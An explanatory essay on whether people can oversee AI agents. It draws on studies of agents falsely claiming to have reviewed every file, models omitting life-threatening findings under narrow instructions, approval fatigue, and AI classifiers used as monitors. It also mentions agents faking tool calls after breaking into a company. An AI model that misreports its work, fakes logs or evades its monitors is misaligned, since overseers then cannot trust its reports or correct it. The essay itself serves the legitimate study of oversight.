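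When the pipeline software mislabelled a pressure drop as a faulty transmitter, someone could still question the label. But an AI agent can go wrong by never opening the file that would have changed its answer. Its report then doesn't show that anything was missed, and every detail in it may be correct.

### One task from instruction to summary

Suppose the pipeline company wants to raise the pressure on its northern line. An engineer asks an agent to read all 60 inspection reports on the line and list every section with serious corrosion. Half an hour later she has a one-page summary.

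| Point in the task | What the agent does | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Takes serious corrosion as its target | Her own request |
| Plan | Proposes to search the reports, read the relevant ones and compile a list | A short plan, which she approves |
| Selection | Searches for the word "corrosion" and opens 41 of the 60 reports | File names scrolling past, if she is watching |
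| Reading | Reads only the start of some long reports | Nothing, unless she opens the detailed output |
| Delegation | Passes some reports to a second agent and adopts its findings | A note that the second agent has finished |
| Interpretation | Classes two borderline sections as safe | Perhaps a sentence of reasoning |
| Permission | Requests access to save the list in the maintenance system | A prompt with the command, which she approves |
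| Final summary | Writes that it reviewed all 60 reports and that three sections need repair | A clear page that cites three reports |

One of the reports the agent didn't open describes "wall loss", another name for corrosion. A report it did open mentions a crack in a weld. The summary includes neither. The engineer can look up all three citations, find them correct, and still miss both findings, because they are in reports that the summary does not cite.

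She could catch the false claim about the 60 reports by checking the log, where the software that runs the agent records each command and its result. Provided the agent cannot alter it, the log is independent evidence of which files the agent opened, but not of whether the two borderline sections are safe.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

False claims of a complete review are common in at least some kinds of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 12 AI models five jobs that each required reviewing a set of files, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to take in, and the researchers planted one to four defects in each. They also asked the agents to explain what their reviews had covered.

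They then compared each final report with the log. They counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line unique to it.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

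In 80 percent of the runs where files were left unopened, the report omitted or denied the gap. The agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew to look further.

The agents falsely claimed a full review 409 times. Even if all 366 runs that opened every file also claimed a full review, only 47 percent of the claims would have been true.

Delegation improved the agents' reviews more than their reports on those reviews. When the researchers required agents from six of the models to use subagents (other agents that take over part of a job), the agents more often opened every file. But in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent did not disclose this.

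Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent did the work. They deliberately made the jobs demanding, since simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their rates do not apply to agents' work in general. They cite Tang and colleagues' field study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23 percent of the episodes of misbehaviour. Because this is a share of episodes rather than sessions, users can't infer from it how often to expect an inaccurate report.

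### Findings that nobody asked for

The crack in the weld is a different problem, because the agent had read about it but left it out when the engineer asked about corrosion. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested for this kind of omission with 64 invented radiology cases, written as text. Each case described a lung nodule (a small growth) and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the lung.

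Four models received each case with three different instructions. When asked to report all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

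Shin calls the difference the *inattentional gap*. A case scores 1 if the model reports the finding under the open instruction but omits it under the narrow one, and 0 if it reports the finding under both. The average includes only cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction, so a model's inability to recognise a condition doesn't count towards the gap.

The name comes from research on people who overlook something obvious while concentrating on a task. In one experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 83 percent of radiologists searching the scan for nodules failed to report it. Shin similarly placed a star or a disc on chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image.

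The objection that the models were only following instructions is convincing when they were told to report only the nodule. It is weaker when they were asked for a detailed work-up, because that request did not forbid anything and a doctor who received it would be expected to mention a collapsing lung.

Language models do not inevitably omit the dangerous finding. In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 omitted it from every valid response to a narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from at least 91 percent, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases. However, GPT-5 produced only nine usable comparisons for the detailed work-up, AI models judged all the answers, and companies have since released newer models that may behave differently.

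Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models produced the requested nodule work-up in 91 percent of cases. The engineer could partly guard against this by adding an open question, such as whether the reports contain anything else that would matter at a higher pressure.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Most of the available field data on overseers come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

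Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about commands, which suggests that many did not find the prompts worth reading.

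Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. They may have wanted something else without having spotted a mistake, but they had evidently read the plans. A plan is also a better place to question an agent's assumptions than a single command. The engineer could have noticed from the plan that the agent meant to search for a keyword, and told it to open every report instead.

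People oversee agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rose to more than 40 percent by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

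In Baum and Laux's terms, these people moved from in the loop to on the loop. They stopped approving the agent's actions in advance but could still interrupt it. It's unclear how well they used that ability, since a person may interrupt an agent to correct an error, add a request or stop a slow job.

### When people have to find the error

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

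The company was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own computers. People protecting their own files would probably do better. Even so, such a low refusal rate for commands the company considered clearly dangerous is strong evidence against relying on these prompts.

Refusing a command is output approval. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing re-assessment. They studied whether people would question an agent's apparently finished work. Each of the 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail. In the other two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements.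 The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants dealt with visible failures readily but left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Time and knowledge mattered more. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though finding a defect also gives people more to do. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people had apparently not learned to supervise agents just by using them.

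A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating with a larger group. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen the results of their earlier work.

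A longer account of the agent's steps does not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who had the agent's full list of actions, with summaries in between, still missed small errors that had large effects.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

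Mitchell and colleagues argue that such failures reinforce one another, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to supervise it while trying to get her own work done, and it produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than she can read them. If it took 200 actions in 20 minutes, for example, she would have six seconds for each. She begins to approve actions out of habit and follows the work less closely. She also gets less practice at doing the work herself, which leaves her less able to judge the next result.

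They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simple summaries over ones that invite scrutiny.

This position paper presents no new data, and some steps in its argument have stronger support than others. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is good evidence for the effect of volume. The evidence for lost skill is less direct, coming partly from people's own reports and partly from other tasks, such as an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM.

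The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started to use AI. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too.

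The experienced Claude Code users approved fewer single steps but interrupted more, which complicates the argument. They may have learned where an agent is likely to go wrong, or given it harder jobs. Giving up a check that catches one dangerous command in seven is a small loss if people use the time to examine the plan and the result, but the interruption figures do not establish whether they do.

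Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This difference may make adapting harder, but only a study that follows the same overseers for months could show whether people manage it.

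### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help control gas and electricity supplies. Most uses of coding agents fall outside this class, and an agent that reads inspection reports for an oil pipeline probably would too.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

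Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
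- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the EU AI Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

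Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as describing a corrective role. In their view, it is satisfied only if the person in a position to intervene is also prepared and able to do so effectively. The recent studies suggest that this is hard to achieve.

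| Duty | Evidence from recent studies |
|---|---|
| Notice anomalies | A false claim of a full review looked like a true one until Smyth and colleagues compared it with the log |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The participants of Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the check was incomplete and still missed most silent defects |
| Interpret the output correctly | A correct work-up of a nodule can leave out a finding that threatens the patient's life, as Shin found |
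| Override the output | All of Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, and 86 percent approved it |
| Have the necessary competence | Advanced programmers resolved more than three times as large a share of silent defects as beginners |
| Keep logs | With a log of each file opened, a simple program can find the files that an agent skipped |

The findings support what Article 26 requires on competence and logs. They give less reason to expect that awareness of automation bias or the power to override will help much. An overseer overrides a system only if something makes her doubt it. Neither article expressly requires that she have evidence from outside the system, though a provider could supply it voluntarily, or a court could decide that effective oversight requires it.

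Most of these studies involved programmers or testers using coding agents. A trained official who reviews one benefit claim at a time might do better, especially if she has the original documents.

### The critics of oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the presence of a human is reassuring, and they shift responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the person overseeing the algorithm.

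Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. The AI Act partly addresses his criticism, because it requires risk management, testing and accuracy as well as oversight. But the Act does not expressly require a test of whether real overseers catch the system's mistakes.

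His proposal suits an algorithm that does one job for years. It is harder to apply to an agent that reviews pipeline reports one day and drafts contracts the next, since nobody can test oversight of every task in advance. An organisation could still test its overseers on the tasks where mistakes would be most serious.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that folds up in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails. Her cases include the Three Mile Island accident, which early accounts blamed on the operators whom the valve's light had misled.

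The engineer with the 60 reports is in a similar position. She approved the plan and the final command, and AI companies commonly advise users to check what their systems produce. If the line bursts, the records will show her approvals more clearly than the fact that she had to judge half an hour's work from one page.

Elish's idea explains who gets the blame, but not whether that person could have prevented the harm. The captain's adviser on the *Vincennes* had the correct altitude in front of him. An overseer deserves a share of the responsibility if she had the evidence and the time and authority to act on it. An investigator can determine this case by case.

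In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated system without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, keeping the system running in an emergency, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down.

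Some of these roles conflict. Someone who has to slow a process down will be bad at keeping it moving, and someone who will be blamed for every error has a reason to defend a past approval. A person whose role is to reassure the public does not need the skills to catch mistakes, so an organisation may not look for those skills. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to name the intended role and then regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines so that a person can fill it.

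This criticism is the easiest for an organisation to act on. The pipeline company could make the engineer responsible for the repair list and ask a colleague to check what the agent left out. The colleague would be a re-assessor, and her success would not depend on finishing the list.

### More layers, and AI systems as second assessors

One reply to the critics is that no single person should have to catch everything. Baum and Laux write that people can correct a system by watching it live, by reviewing its work periodically, or by setting limits in advance and revising them as they learn how it behaves. They think limits set in advance may still be useful for agents that act too fast for anyone to watch.

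Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever checks a result does not benefit from approving it.

Other AI systems can add further checks. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have defaulted to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and the user no longer has to approve it. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers.

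Anthropic's figures also suggest that a person would add little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too.

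This classifier judges whether an action is dangerous, so it would not have found the wall loss or the crack. A second system can re-assess the picture only if it sees more than the first system's report. In one of Shin's tests, GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 cases and omitted the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received both the report and the original description for each case, with an open instruction to look for critical omissions, and found all 24.

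The result is impressive, but the test was so small that even with 24 successes out of 24, the true failure rate could still be about 12 percent. The second model also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with nothing dangerous to find. At that rate, if one report in 100 omitted something critical, people would receive about 12 false alerts for each real one. Shin did not test whether the first model would have caught its own omissions when given the open instruction, so changing the instruction may have mattered more than changing the model.

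The main worry about using a second AI system to check the first is that it may share the first one's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this when one system writes software and another checks it. It divides the checker's miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the two systems fail independently. A higher ratio means that the checker misses the first system's errors, which it is there to find, more often than the planted ones.

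Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent leaves something important out of 5 percent of its reports. A second system checks the reports and misses 10 percent of the omissions that testers plant, but 40 percent of the agent's own. Then 2 percent of all reports contain an omission that the second system misses, four times the 0.5 percent expected from the test with planted omissions.

Buying the second system from another company may not help much, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. He hypothesizes more broadly that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together, but says nobody has measured this directly yet.

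He expects more independence from checks that work in a different way, such as mathematical proofs and programs that follow fixed rules. Comparing an agent's report with its log is one such check. It cannot judge whether a section of pipe is safe, but it does not use a language model's standard for a complete review. It works only if the agent cannot change the log. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

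The engineer could easily combine several of these checks. A short program would list the 19 reports that the agent never opened. A second model, given an open-ended question, could read all 60 reports and might find the crack. Reading six random reports herself would be a weaker safeguard, because she would have only a 19 percent chance of picking at least one of the two that matter.

The engineer would still have to find some errors herself. Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over the specification, meaning what the system is supposed to achieve. The engineer had asked for a list of corroded sections, but she needed to know whether the line could take a higher pressure. A system that checks the list against her request will pass it if every corroded section is there, even if the list doesn't answer her question about pressure.
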